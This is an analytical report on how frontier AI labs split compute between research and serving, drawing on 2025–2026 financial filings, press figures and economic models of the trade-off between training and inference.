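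Anthropic likely has to buy expensive short-term capacity because it was cautious about buying compute earlier. In February, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would go bankrupt if it bought enough compute for tenfold yearly growth but grew only fivefold. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, adds that Amodei accepted the risk of being unable to meet all the demand.

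### The contracts

By autumn, Anthropic had signed up for far more compute than it had planned to use. Under a deal made in May, it pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025. Amazon, Anthropic's largest partner, committed another $25 billion of equity to it in April, according to InterCapital.

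Published totals for the commitments differ widely:

| Date (2026) | Source | What the total covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | The Information, via Parekh | Compute deals | $517bn |
| 26 October | Forlini | Compute | $542–567bn |
| 27 October | Tully | Commitments | $441bn |
| 28 October | Mowshowitz | Compute | roughly $800bn |
| 3 November | EconoTimes | Purchases and leases | $895.4bn |
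| 3 November | EconoTimes | Estimated compute payments outside that total | $150–175bn |

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared the $517 billion with OpenAI's $750 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives the lowest figure. Tully's article appeared a day after Forlini's and drew on the same prospectus, so its figure must cover fewer obligations. The last two rows come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and total more than $1 trillion.

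Roughly $448 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due before the end of 2030, which makes it the most useful figure for projections to that year. It is about 52% of the $856 billion in spending that OpenAI projected in its July presentation. The comparison probably understates Anthropic's plans, since existing commitments are normally a minimum, while OpenAI's figure covers everything it expects to buy. Even so, Anthropic previously planned to spend less than a third as much as OpenAI and is now committed to at least half as much, though over a longer period.

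Anthropic had $131 billion on hand at the time of the filing, according to Mowshowitz. Subtracting that from $448 billion leaves $317 billion that revenue or new investors would have to cover, or about $75 billion a year through 2030. Third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year, before subtracting other costs. Epoch AI nevertheless concludes from Anthropic's build-out that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth.

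### The missing split

Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), give only a combined amount for "compute and infrastructure", without dividing it between research and serving. R&D World reports that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of the year. This can't be only research compute, because it is more than the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure in those six months, so much of it must be pay and other costs.

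In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements that would let the public follow that development, including how labs allocate compute. For one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute, and research driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Both figures are shares of research compute, so they don't show how Anthropic divides its compute between research and serving models.

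The accounts do set some limits on the split. Serving is the main direct cost of revenue, so an assumed gross margin gives a rough serving bill, and the rest of the compute is research. For the first nine months of 2026, with $33.2 billion of revenue and $18.8 billion of compute, the results in billions of dollars are:

| Assumed gross margin | Serving | Research compute | Training share |
|---|---|---|---|
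| 40% (as in 2025) | 19.9 | below zero | – |
| 50% | 16.6 | 2.2 | 12% |
| 60% | 13.3 | 5.5 | 29% |
| 70% | 10.0 | 8.9 | 47% |
| 80% | 6.6 | 12.2 | 65% |

If Anthropic's margin had stayed at its 2025 level, serving would have cost more than all the compute the company bought, so either the margin has risen or direct costs include something other than compute. The most likely other cost is the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies that resell its models, which came to 8% of revenue in 2025. If direct costs include these fees at that rate, every training share in the table rises by about 14 percentage points.

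The 50% row is also hard to believe without those fees. It would mean that research compute had fallen from $4.1 billion in 2025 to an annual rate of $3 billion, while total compute spending more than tripled. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, has said that the company keeps a minimum amount of compute for model development even if customers become harder to serve, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Because this minimum is an amount and not a percentage, the training share could still fall a long way. With a 60% margin, for instance, it would have halved since 2025 while research spending rose by about 80%.

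### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

In 2025 Anthropic devoted a larger share of its compute to research than OpenAI did. OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In billions of dollars:

| 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| Research compute | 4.1 | about 8 |
| Inference | 2.7 | 8.4 |
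| Research compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $0.61 |
| Inference per dollar of revenue | $0.60 | $0.64 |
| Training share | 60% | 49% |

OpenAI's larger number of free users seems to explain why its training share was lower than Anthropic's. InterCapital estimates that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers. OpenAI spent nearly half of its inference budget on free users, and without that spending its training share would have been about 64%, slightly above Anthropic's. But even with OpenAI's free users included, the two companies spent almost the same amount on inference per dollar of revenue, so Anthropic's paying customers must have been much more expensive to serve, relative to what they paid, than OpenAI's.

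The companies differed more in research compute per dollar of revenue. Anthropic's ratio was higher because it spent about half as much as OpenAI on research compute but had only a third of the sales. A simpler explanation than a more research-heavy strategy is that a lab has to spend several billion dollars a year to compete at the frontier, whatever its sales.

If that is right, Anthropic's training share should have fallen as its revenue grew rapidly in 2026, and it probably did. Total compute spending has fallen to 57 cents per dollar of revenue, so research compute must be well below its 2025 level of 91 cents. To match the 69% training share that OpenAI forecast for 2026, Anthropic would need a gross margin of about 82%, or 74% if direct costs include fees to cloud partners. Either would be a very large increase from 40%. OpenAI is probably now planning for a higher training share than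 Anthropic, a reversal of their earlier positions.

Anthropic's research compute may still grow quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, they produce more ideas that need testing, so the company has a strong incentive to add research compute in proportion. This would slow the fall in the training share, but could reverse it only if research compute grew faster than serving compute. That seems unlikely in a year when revenue has grown more than sevenfold.

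Anthropic and OpenAI account for cloud sales differently, which makes the 2025 gap between their training shares look smaller than it is. Anthropic paid for the computing behind cloud companies' sales, while OpenAI did not. Epoch AI estimates that this computing was roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Leaving it out would raise Anthropic's training share from 60% to 67%. Counting it for OpenAI would add up to 25% to OpenAI's compute, all of it inference, and lower its training share from 49% to as little as 39%.

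The accounting matters more when comparing efficiency. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion. That is about $1.43 per dollar of expected revenue, compared with 57 cents for Anthropic. OpenAI has estimated that its own accounting rules would cut Anthropic's revenue by about a quarter. If Anthropic's compute spending stayed the same, that cut would raise its figure to 76 cents, still about half of OpenAI's. Accounting therefore doesn't explain most of the gap, which is most likely because OpenAI is spending far more on research relative to its sales.

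### Google, Meta and xAI

The other three large American labs belong to companies that have other businesses and report to shareholders on the group as a whole. Alphabet, Google's parent, projected capital spending of up to $185 billion for 2026, and Meta projected up to $135 billion. Neither figure shows how much is for the AI lab or how much is for research rather than serving.

Google comes closest to describing an allocation. Its chief financial officer has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025 and that slightly more than half would in 2026. But both halves include some of Google DeepMind's work. The cloud half includes business use of DeepMind's Gemini models and chips rented to outsiders such as Anthropic. The other half includes DeepMind's research, consumer uses of Gemini, and unrelated work such as choosing advertisements.

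Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half of Google's working fleet and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, with a 90% interval from 32% to 67%. The research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40% of Google's compute. Together, the two central estimates imply that training takes 87% of DeepMind's compute. That share drops to 60% at the top of Epoch AI's interval, while at the bottom the two estimates contradict each other, because training would take more compute than DeepMind's total.

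Alphabet also reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which was $16.8 billion in 2025. It consists mainly of shared AI research but also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. Epoch AI treats the expense as weak evidence that DeepMind used on the order of a million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, which would be about 63% of the lab's estimated total.

Meta discloses less, but in early 2025 it told investors that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs gets between 33% and 80% of the company's compute, but calls this estimate rough. How the lab divides its share is unknown.

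SpaceX, which bought xAI and now calls the lab SpaceXAI, has published figures that resemble a split. Its prospectus shows that "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs rose by $1.44 billion in research and $412 million in cost of revenue between 2024 and 2025, so research accounted for 78% of the increase. However, cost of revenue includes running the social network X. Depreciation of AI chips is a separate item that rose by another $1.67 billion, and depending on how much of that belongs to research, the research share of the combined increase could be anything from 41% to 88%. These are changes over a single year, and the business has since changed. SpaceX now rents computing to Anthropic and has agreed to supply Google with 110,000 chips from October 2026, so its total capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to how much its own lab uses.

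At the end of 2025, the five labs had a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's central estimates:

| Lab | H100-equivalents | Part of the five-lab total | Evidence on the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% | Estimate for 2025, forecast through 2030 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% | Indirect |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% | Estimate for 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% | None |
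| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% | Indirect |

There is no usable split, even for past years, for three of the labs, which together hold more than half of the compute. If OpenAI's training share was 50% and Anthropic's 60%, and the other three averaged somewhere between 40% and 80%, the combined share in 2025 was between 47% and 68%. It is therefore unclear whether frontier labs as a group used more compute for research or for serving that year. Claims about how frontier labs will divide their compute in 2030 rest on a forecast from one company with little more than a quarter of the compute. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a reason to doubt that the others will divide theirs in the same way.

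## How spending has compared with the forecasts so far

OpenAI overspent its 2025 plans for both serving and research, by broadly similar proportions. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran short of computing, both bought more at high prices, and there is no clear sign that either cut research to free up computing for paying customers.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at $5 billion for research and $1.8 billion for inference, a training share of 74%. These are the earliest figures for OpenAI's split, and they come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. They presumably leave out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

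Epoch AI found the inference figure plausible because it implied a margin of about 50% on $3.7 billion of revenue. The audited accounts that Zitron obtained imply a much lower gross margin for that year, 28%. These are their main lines, in billions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 3.5× |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 2.5× |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 2.8× |
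| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 5.2× |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 1.7× |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 | 2.7× |

OpenAI's cost of revenue grew more slowly than its revenue, so its audited gross margin rose to 43% in 2025. The Decoder, however, reported that the company's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. The two measures probably treat free users and Microsoft's share of revenue differently. Sevilla and colleagues note that under standard accounting rules, Microsoft's share, about $2.6 billion in 2025, should count as a direct cost. Adding the $4.5 billion spent on serving paying users gives $7.1 billion, close to the audited cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. The approximately $3.9 billion spent on free users would then be counted under sales and marketing, which would explain why that expense grew fivefold.

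This fits the totals but not the payments to Microsoft. Little of that money is in the marketing line, so other suppliers would have had to provide about $3.4 billion of free serving. But OpenAI paid Microsoft $14.6 billion excluding the revenue share ($17.2 billion with it), which leaves only $1.7 billion of its reported $16.3 billion cloud bill for all other suppliers. Either some of the free serving is in cost of revenue after all, or the reported cloud bill is too low.

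The best figure for all inference in 2025 therefore comes from outside the audited accounts. Sacra's $8.4 billion is probably more accurate than the $8.8 billion implied by the 33% margin, because the latter may include small direct costs other than compute.

Research compute is harder to isolate, because the $19.18 billion of research and development spending includes pay. OpenAI awarded its employees $6 billion of stock in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues assume that 60% of staff costs belong to research and that the average salary is about $310,000, plus 40% for benefits. With an average of 3,000 employees, a guess based on mid-year headcount, research pay comes to about $4.4 billion, including 60% of the stock. Subtracting that leaves $14.8 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft. Zitron believes the Microsoft payments were most likely for training. The remaining $4.2 billion could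 be computing from other suppliers, training data, contractors or something else.

With inference at $8.4 billion, the training share in 2025 depends on how much of this was compute:

| What counts as research compute | Amount ($bn) | Training share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | about 8 | 49% |
| Research payments to Microsoft | 10.6 | 56% |
| All research and development except pay | 14.8 | 64% |

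The middle row is better supported than the other two, but it puts total compute spending at $19 billion, $2.7 billion more than the reported cloud bill. Unpaid bills could explain the difference if the cloud figure counts only cash payments. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year.

In all three cases, the training share fell from Epoch AI's figure of 74% for 2024 because serving grew faster than research. OpenAI's February 2026 forecast implied a training share of about 69% for 2026. If either of the first two estimates is right, OpenAI was planning to reverse most of its recent shift towards serving.

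Cash burn is a poor guide to how much computing OpenAI used, because a company can use a lot of computing before it pays its suppliers. The Next Web's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) puts the operating loss at close to $8 billion, excluding restructuring and other non-cash charges, but that figure matches OpenAI's cash burn for the year. The audited operating loss was $20.9 billion before restructuring charges. Stock awards explain $6 billion of the gap between the audited loss and cash burn, and unpaid bills may explain part of the rest.

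### OpenAI's results in 2026

OpenAI had $5.7 billion in revenue and burned $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter of 2026, Munene reports in *OpenAI First-Quarter Cash Burn Reaches $3.7 Billion Ahead of Planned US IPO*. At that pace it would burn about $15 billion in the year, below the $25 billion it forecast in February. It now expects to burn $45 billion in the year, so it would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the remaining three quarters.

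OpenAI's cash burn in the first half of 2025 was also a poor guide to the full year. The company burned $2.5 billion in those six months (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025, *OpenAI's First Half Results*) and about $5.5 billion in the next six.

More is known about the second and third quarters, because the Wall Street Journal saw investor documents. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, with adjusted operating losses of $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion. Adding revenue and loss gives costs of $16.8 billion and $20.9 billion. These exclude stock awards, which were another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). With stock included, OpenAI's third-quarter costs were more than two thirds of its costs for all of 2025.

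The press accounts don't divide these costs, but inference probably cost between $4.8 billion and $6.7 billion in the third quarter. The low estimate is based on a gross margin of 52%, the bottom of OpenAI's forecast range, and the high estimate on a margin still at 33%. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively during 2026, which makes the high estimate more plausible. If its margin had stayed at 33% all year, inference would have cost $15 billion by the end of September, more than the $14.1 billion that Sacra gives as the full-year projection.

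Estimating OpenAI's research compute requires guessing its other costs. In 2025, costs other than compute and stock averaged about $2.9 billion a quarter, if Epoch AI's compute estimate is right. If they had doubled by the third quarter of 2026, research compute would be $8.4–10.3 billion and the training share 56–68%. If they had tripled, research compute would be $5.5–7.4 billion and the training share 45–61%. The February forecast of $32 billion for training works out at $8 billion a quarter, so OpenAI could be somewhat ahead of or behind its training plan. Its training share was probably a little below the forecast 69%, mainly because revenue, and serving costs with it, had grown faster than expected.

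### A higher research share at Anthropic

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Downing estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

A third of the bill would be about $3 billion, or 18 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with the roughly 60 cents per dollar that Anthropic spent on inference in 2025. If serving is the only direct cost, Downing's estimate implies a margin of at least 82%, which looked unlikely for a company that had been at 40% a few months earlier. Cheaper inference could explain part of the change. A difference in definitions could too, since the earlier figure came from a forecast gross margin and the new one may leave out some computing behind free use or cloud companies' sales.

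If the estimate is right, Anthropic's training share rose from 60% in 2025 to around two thirds in the first half of 2026, even as its revenue multiplied. The company would have been spending on research compute at an annual rate of about $12 billion, roughly three times the 2025 amount. Rapid revenue growth therefore does not necessarily lower the training share, at least while the cost of serving each dollar of revenue is falling quickly.

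The split could be quite different in the third quarter, when Anthropic's compute expense rose by about $4.3 billion from the second. Training's share would have been about 69% if serving customers still cost 18 cents per dollar of revenue, but would have dropped to about 35% if all the extra spending went on serving them.

### How far off the forecasts were

OpenAI's serving costs in 2025 exceeded its plan mainly because each dollar of revenue cost more to serve. The Decoder reports that the cost of running its models quadrupled, while revenue grew 3.5-fold. Inference spending grew 4.7-fold if Epoch AI's estimate of $1.8 billion for 2024 is used, but only 3.5-fold if another reported figure of $2.4 billion, which includes hosting, is used. At OpenAI's target margin of 46%, direct costs would have been $7.1 billion on the revenue it earned. Its actual margin was 33%, which put direct costs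 at $8.8 billion, $1.7 billion (about 24%) higher.

This leaves out any extra serving that came with unexpected revenue, and sources disagree about how much revenue was unexpected. The Decoder says OpenAI beat its forecast by $100 million, but The Next Web puts the company's target at $10 billion, about $3 billion less than it earned. Both could be right if the $10 billion came from an older plan. Serving cost $3.4 billion more than forecast in that plan, and about half of the overrun came from higher revenue.

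Research exceeded its budget too. By September 2025, OpenAI's planned training spending for the year was nearly 30% above its earlier budget of around $7 billion. If all of the research payments to Microsoft were for computing, the overrun was closer to 50%. Given how uncertain the inputs are, the overruns for research and for serving customers are similar in size, so they don't support a simple account in which growing customer demand crowds out research.

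Despite this, both of OpenAI's forecasts of its 2025 cash burn were within about $1 billion of the actual figure. A forecast of total burn can evidently be close even when the forecasts of individual costs are far off.

Forecasts for later years have been much less accurate. OpenAI's forecast of its 2026 cash burn rose from $8 billion in early 2025 to $45 billion by December 2026. Research spending explains the rise between September 2025 and February 2026, when the training forecast for 2026 grew by $13 billion and expected burn grew by only $8 billion. The cause of the $20 billion increase since February is less clear, as revenue was also beating expectations during that time.

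Anthropic's spending in 2025 was closer to its forecast. It had expected servers to cost about 140% of revenue, and its reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion was 148% of its $4.6 billion in revenue. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, puts compute and infrastructure spending at $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025, or 172% of revenue, so the ratio must have dropped sharply towards the end of the year. Anthropic's longer forecasts were wrong mainly about revenue.

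### What happened when computing ran short

OpenAI's research spending went over budget in 2025, when it also had to buy expensive capacity at short notice, so it wasn't paying for the extra serving by holding down research spending. Research teams may still have waited longer for chips, since annual spending doesn't show who got the available machines in a busy month.

Anthropic bought more short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, spending $5 billion on it. Without those purchases, its compute spending would have fallen from the second quarter. *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) points out that a lab can have customers ready before its cheaper contracted capacity is available.

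Expensive compute was only part of the reason for Anthropic's operating loss that quarter. The company also recorded a non-cash charge of $1.96 billion for matching charitable donations, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). That charge was larger than the $1.5 billion swing from profit to loss. Excluding donations and stock awards, operating profit rose slightly, from $2.24 billion to $2.46 billion, but fell from 19% of revenue to 15%. Anthropic could afford high computing prices without cutting research, so the quarter is weak evidence of what it would cut if it couldn't.

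Anthropic can easily give up some of its extra capacity. InterCapital reports that either side can end Anthropic's rental deal with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would owe $3.75 billion over the notice period, which is small compared with its long-term contracts. But if SpaceX ended the deal, Anthropic could have to choose within three months whether to use its remaining chips for customers or research.

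Anthropic and OpenAI both cut prices, although they could have raised them until demand matched the computing they had. Anthropic estimated that its cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. OpenAI's cuts helped revive its revenue growth, according to Dina, citing Bloomberg. Both companies seem to have cared more about keeping customers from going to rivals than about their profit margins.

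OpenAI's shutdown of its video product, Sora, in 2026 is the clearest case of a lab withdrawing computing from a use. TechSpot links the shutdown to the cost of running AI at scale and says OpenAI's leadership signalled a tighter focus on core products at around the same time. Sora made little money, and Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it had cost about $250 million to run by December 2025. At its peak, users were generating almost seven million videos a day. Under the estimate's assumptions about price and video length, that would cost nearly $6 million a day, or about $2 billion a year, which is about a quarter of OpenAI's entire inference bill for 2025.

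These cases suggest that labs accept lower profit margins first, then cut back on products that bring in little revenue. They have not visibly reduced computing for paying customers or for research. The evidence is weaker for research, because outsiders may not notice a delayed experiment, whereas customers complain when a product stops working. Anthropic's policy of reserving a minimum amount of computing for model development suggests that it expected customer demand to compete with research.

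### Whether money has been a limit

Labs could keep buying computing at high prices because investors kept financing them. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, which might have made financing harder to get. On 17 November, during the decline, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70–78 each. If the shares sold at those prices, the company would raise $56–63 billion before fees.

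Anthropic had little immediate need for the money. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and another $14.8 billion of available credit, according to Sacra. Its operations also generated $6.6 billion in net cash over the first nine months of the year. Its commitments for the following twelve months were $69.8 billion, so it could have covered about two years of payments at that level without counting any revenue. In the third quarter it was short of chips, and investors could do little to relieve that shortage quickly.

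OpenAI depends more on new financing because it still spends more cash than it brings in. In June, advisers reportedly gave it a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027 to seek the full $1 trillion, according to PitchBook (2026). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing concerns about AI safety. Share prices fell in the autumn, after that decision, which could make it harder to get a $1 trillion valuation in 2027.

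OpenAI probably still has enough money for the next year. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, of which up to $35 billion may depend on conditions attached to Amazon's investment. Reports of its cash at the end of 2025 range from about $25 billion to $40 billion. It expects to burn $85 billion over 2026 and 2027, which would leave it with between $27 billion and $77 billion, assuming investors pay in the rest of the money by then. But under the February forecast, it would burn another $85 billion in 2028, when its training budget was to reach $121 billion. By then it would need new investors, much higher revenue or a smaller budget.

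TechSpot says OpenAI's goal of becoming profitable by 2030 depends partly on lowering training and inference costs. Neither cost is easy to cut quickly, because cancelling experiments saves little cash until the chip contracts end. If money became scarce, labs would probably first sign fewer contracts for later years, and research budgets from 2028 onwards would be the most exposed to cuts.

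## Economic models of the best split

Most estimates and forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic put training's share of compute between about half and three quarters. There is an economic argument for expecting neither training nor serving to dwarf the other, based on a lab's ability to partly substitute one for the other.

### The trade-off between training and inference

In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Ege Erdil observed in 2024 that OpenAI used about as much compute for a year of inference as for training one model, although there was no obvious reason for the two to be similar. OpenAI's models were generating about 36 trillion tokens (word fragments) a year. Models of the time were trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and training takes roughly three times as much compute per token as inference.

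In Erdil's explanation, a lab can improve its model's answers by using more computing to train the model or by using more for inference, the work the model does on each answer. For example, the model can write out its reasoning, or make several attempts and keep the best. The lab can therefore use more of one and less of the other without changing the quality of the answers. As a simple approximation, Erdil assumed that a model with ten times more training needs a tenth as much inference to reach the same quality.

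On that assumption, a lab's quality-adjusted output is proportional to T × I, where T is training compute and I is inference compute. If a lab uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, the product is 100 and the total compute is 101 units. With 10 units for each, the product is still 100, but the total is only 20. With 100 units for training and 1 for inference, the total is back to 101.

To find the cheapest split in general, hold the product at some constant K, so that I = K/T:

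cost = T + K/T

A small increase in training raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by K/T² times that amount. The two effects cancel when T² = K, so T = I.

The exchange rate need not be one for one. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* uses a more general formula:

output ∝ I × T^c

Here c is the number of factors of ten by which a lab can cut inference compute (I) if it increases training compute (T) tenfold. Raising training compute by 1% uses an extra 1% of T and saves about c% of I, so it stops being worthwhile when T = c × I. In other words, the best ratio of training to inference compute equals the ratio of their exponents. If the exponents are 5 for training and 1 for inference, training should get 83% of the compute, and if they are reversed, it should get 17%.

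In that result, the best split doesn't depend on the size of the budget. A lab whose budget grew tenfold would spend ten times as much on both, so this model gives no reason for the training share to fall as a lab gets bigger.

The exponents come mostly from 2023 work by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Epoch AI used for its analysis. For each technique, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the maximum amounts of training and inference compute that a lab could trade for each other, in factors of ten. The last column below applies the formula to their estimates.

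| Technique | Training | Inference | Best training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Searching through possible moves | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Removing parts of a trained model | about 1 | about 1 | 50% |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% |

These estimates are averages over the whole range of each technique, and the rate at the point where a lab operates could be different. Still, one kind of spending should be ten times the other only if the exponent is about 10 or about 0.1, and none of the estimates is close to either value.

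The argument is much better at ruling out extreme splits than at choosing between moderate ones. If an even split is best, a lab that deviates from it pays this much extra for the same output:

| Training share | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2% |
| 70% | 9% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 129% |

A lab that put 70% of its computing budget into training would lose little if that were the wrong split. The trade-off therefore can't show whether OpenAI would do better with the roughly 70% it forecast for most of the decade or the 52% that its forecast implies for 2030.

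### Where the assumptions are weak

As Erdil points out, the trade-off between training and inference only has to hold near the split a lab has chosen, not over many orders of magnitude. But it can stop holding before the lab reaches the best split. If demand requires 1 unit of training and 1,000 of inference, the ideal would be about 32 of each. If more training can cut inference by only a factor of ten, however, the lab has to stop at 10 and 100, with a training share of 9%. Erdil considers this the most plausible way for his conclusion to fail, and it is also the most direct way for inference to dominate computing budgets.

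He also assumes that compute can move freely between uses. Inference depends more than training does on how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory, so the best chips for serving may not be the best for training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that rates chips for inference by their speed, their memory and the links between chips. A lab can buy a different mix of chips over several years, so this mismatch matters more for next month's split than for the split in 2030.

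Someone other than the lab may pay for inference, as Microsoft did for its own sales of OpenAI's models before 2026. A lab that publishes a model for anyone to run also pays for very little of its use. If such a lab considered only its own costs, it would train less and leave others to make up the lost quality with more inference. But customers care about the total cost, so competition for them would push the lab back towards the split between training and inference that minimizes it.

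The most serious problem is that T in the formula is the compute that goes into a model, while most research compute goes to experiments. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel put a typical lab's split at 50% research, 10% development of models for release, and 40% inference. According to Patel, pre-training Anthropic's Mythos model took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had gigawatts available. With Patel's split, training's share is 20% if T covers only development and research is left out of the total, or 60% if T covers both research and development.

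Experiments could have their own exponent, since they find methods that improve every later model. The best split would then be proportional to the three exponents. For Patel's 50:10:40 split to be the best, a tenfold increase in experiments would have to raise the output from each unit of inference about 18-fold. The estimates in the table above don't cover experiments, so they can't be used to check this.

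The split of a yearly budget also depends on how fast models grow. Erdil compares the compute for training a model with the compute for serving it over its whole life, but in any one year a lab serves its current model while training the next. Suppose a lab uses equal compute to train and serve each model, and trains each one a year before serving it. If each model needs twice as much compute as the last, training takes 67% of each year's compute. If each needs three times as much, training takes 75%. Once models stop growing, the share falls to 50%.

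OpenAI's February 2026 forecast has much the same pattern, with training's share falling from around 70% to about half once training spending stops growing. The forecast is consistent with an even split over a model's life, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for it.

### What reasoning models changed

When Villalobos and Atkinson made their estimates, most models answered immediately, using very little inference compute per question. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. They gave labs a practical way to trade training compute for inference compute in an everyday product, and gave researchers a way to measure how much of one can replace the other.

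MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares reasoning models on a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, against 111,300 for models with the full amount. MIRI describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more, but it is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. If each tenfold cut in training compute requires 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, the best training share is 54–58%. It could be lower, because a model with less training is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If each token took a third as much compute, the share would be about 40%.

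Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a range that implies a training share of 50–67%, but it relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it isn't independent support. Reasoning models don't seem to have changed the exchange rate between training and inference compute much.

The choice of model size now depends more on how customers will use the model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) models a lab that knows in advance how much inference it can afford per question. A smaller model can make more attempts for the same money, so the best plan is to train a smaller model on more data than the usual rules recommend. A lab that expects heavy use should therefore put some of its extra money into training.

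Some of the extra inference happens inside the labs as part of training and doesn't lower the training share. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) also draws this distinction.

The extra cost of reasoning may not last, even for outside users. A lab pays for reasoning every time someone asks a question, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Serving costs keep growing only if customers use the savings to ask for more or harder work.

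### GATE, a model of the whole economy

Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI later built the same trade-off into *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy. It has a single planner, rather than competing labs, who tries to maximise people's consumption over time. The planner decides how much of the world's output to invest in chips, in hardware and software research, and in other capital, and how to divide the available compute between training and inference.

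Training compute extends a single continuous run, and as that run grows, AI can do a larger fraction of the tasks in the economy. Inference compute runs the "digital workers" that do those tasks. The planner can also use extra inference on a task that is slightly too hard for the current model. By default, a task that requires ten times the model's current training needs 100 times the minimum inference. This multiplier cannot exceed 100,000, so tasks that require more than about 316 times the current training are impossible until the planner trains further.

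The planner therefore uses some compute for training, to make new tasks possible and reduce the compute that hard ones need, and uses the rest to perform tasks. The share that goes to training is not fixed. Once AI can do every task, training has no further value in the model and drops to zero, which Epoch AI warns is unrealistic.

GATE's results for the years to 2030 are far from what has happened so far. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the default version projects $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025 and 23% growth in the world economy in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. When they made investors unsure how much work AI could automate and assumed that developers captured only part of the benefit, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still many times the actual level. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's post announcing the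 model, recommended treating the results as a qualitative description.

GATE would be a poor guide to the labs' training share even with realistic investment. Because it covers the whole world's AI compute, it starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for inference, 200 times the 5 × 10^25 FLOP of its largest training run. It also measures software research in money, based on researchers' pay, so its training figure leaves out the compute for experiments. Extrapolations of current trends, such as Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, are more useful for estimating the size of future training runs.

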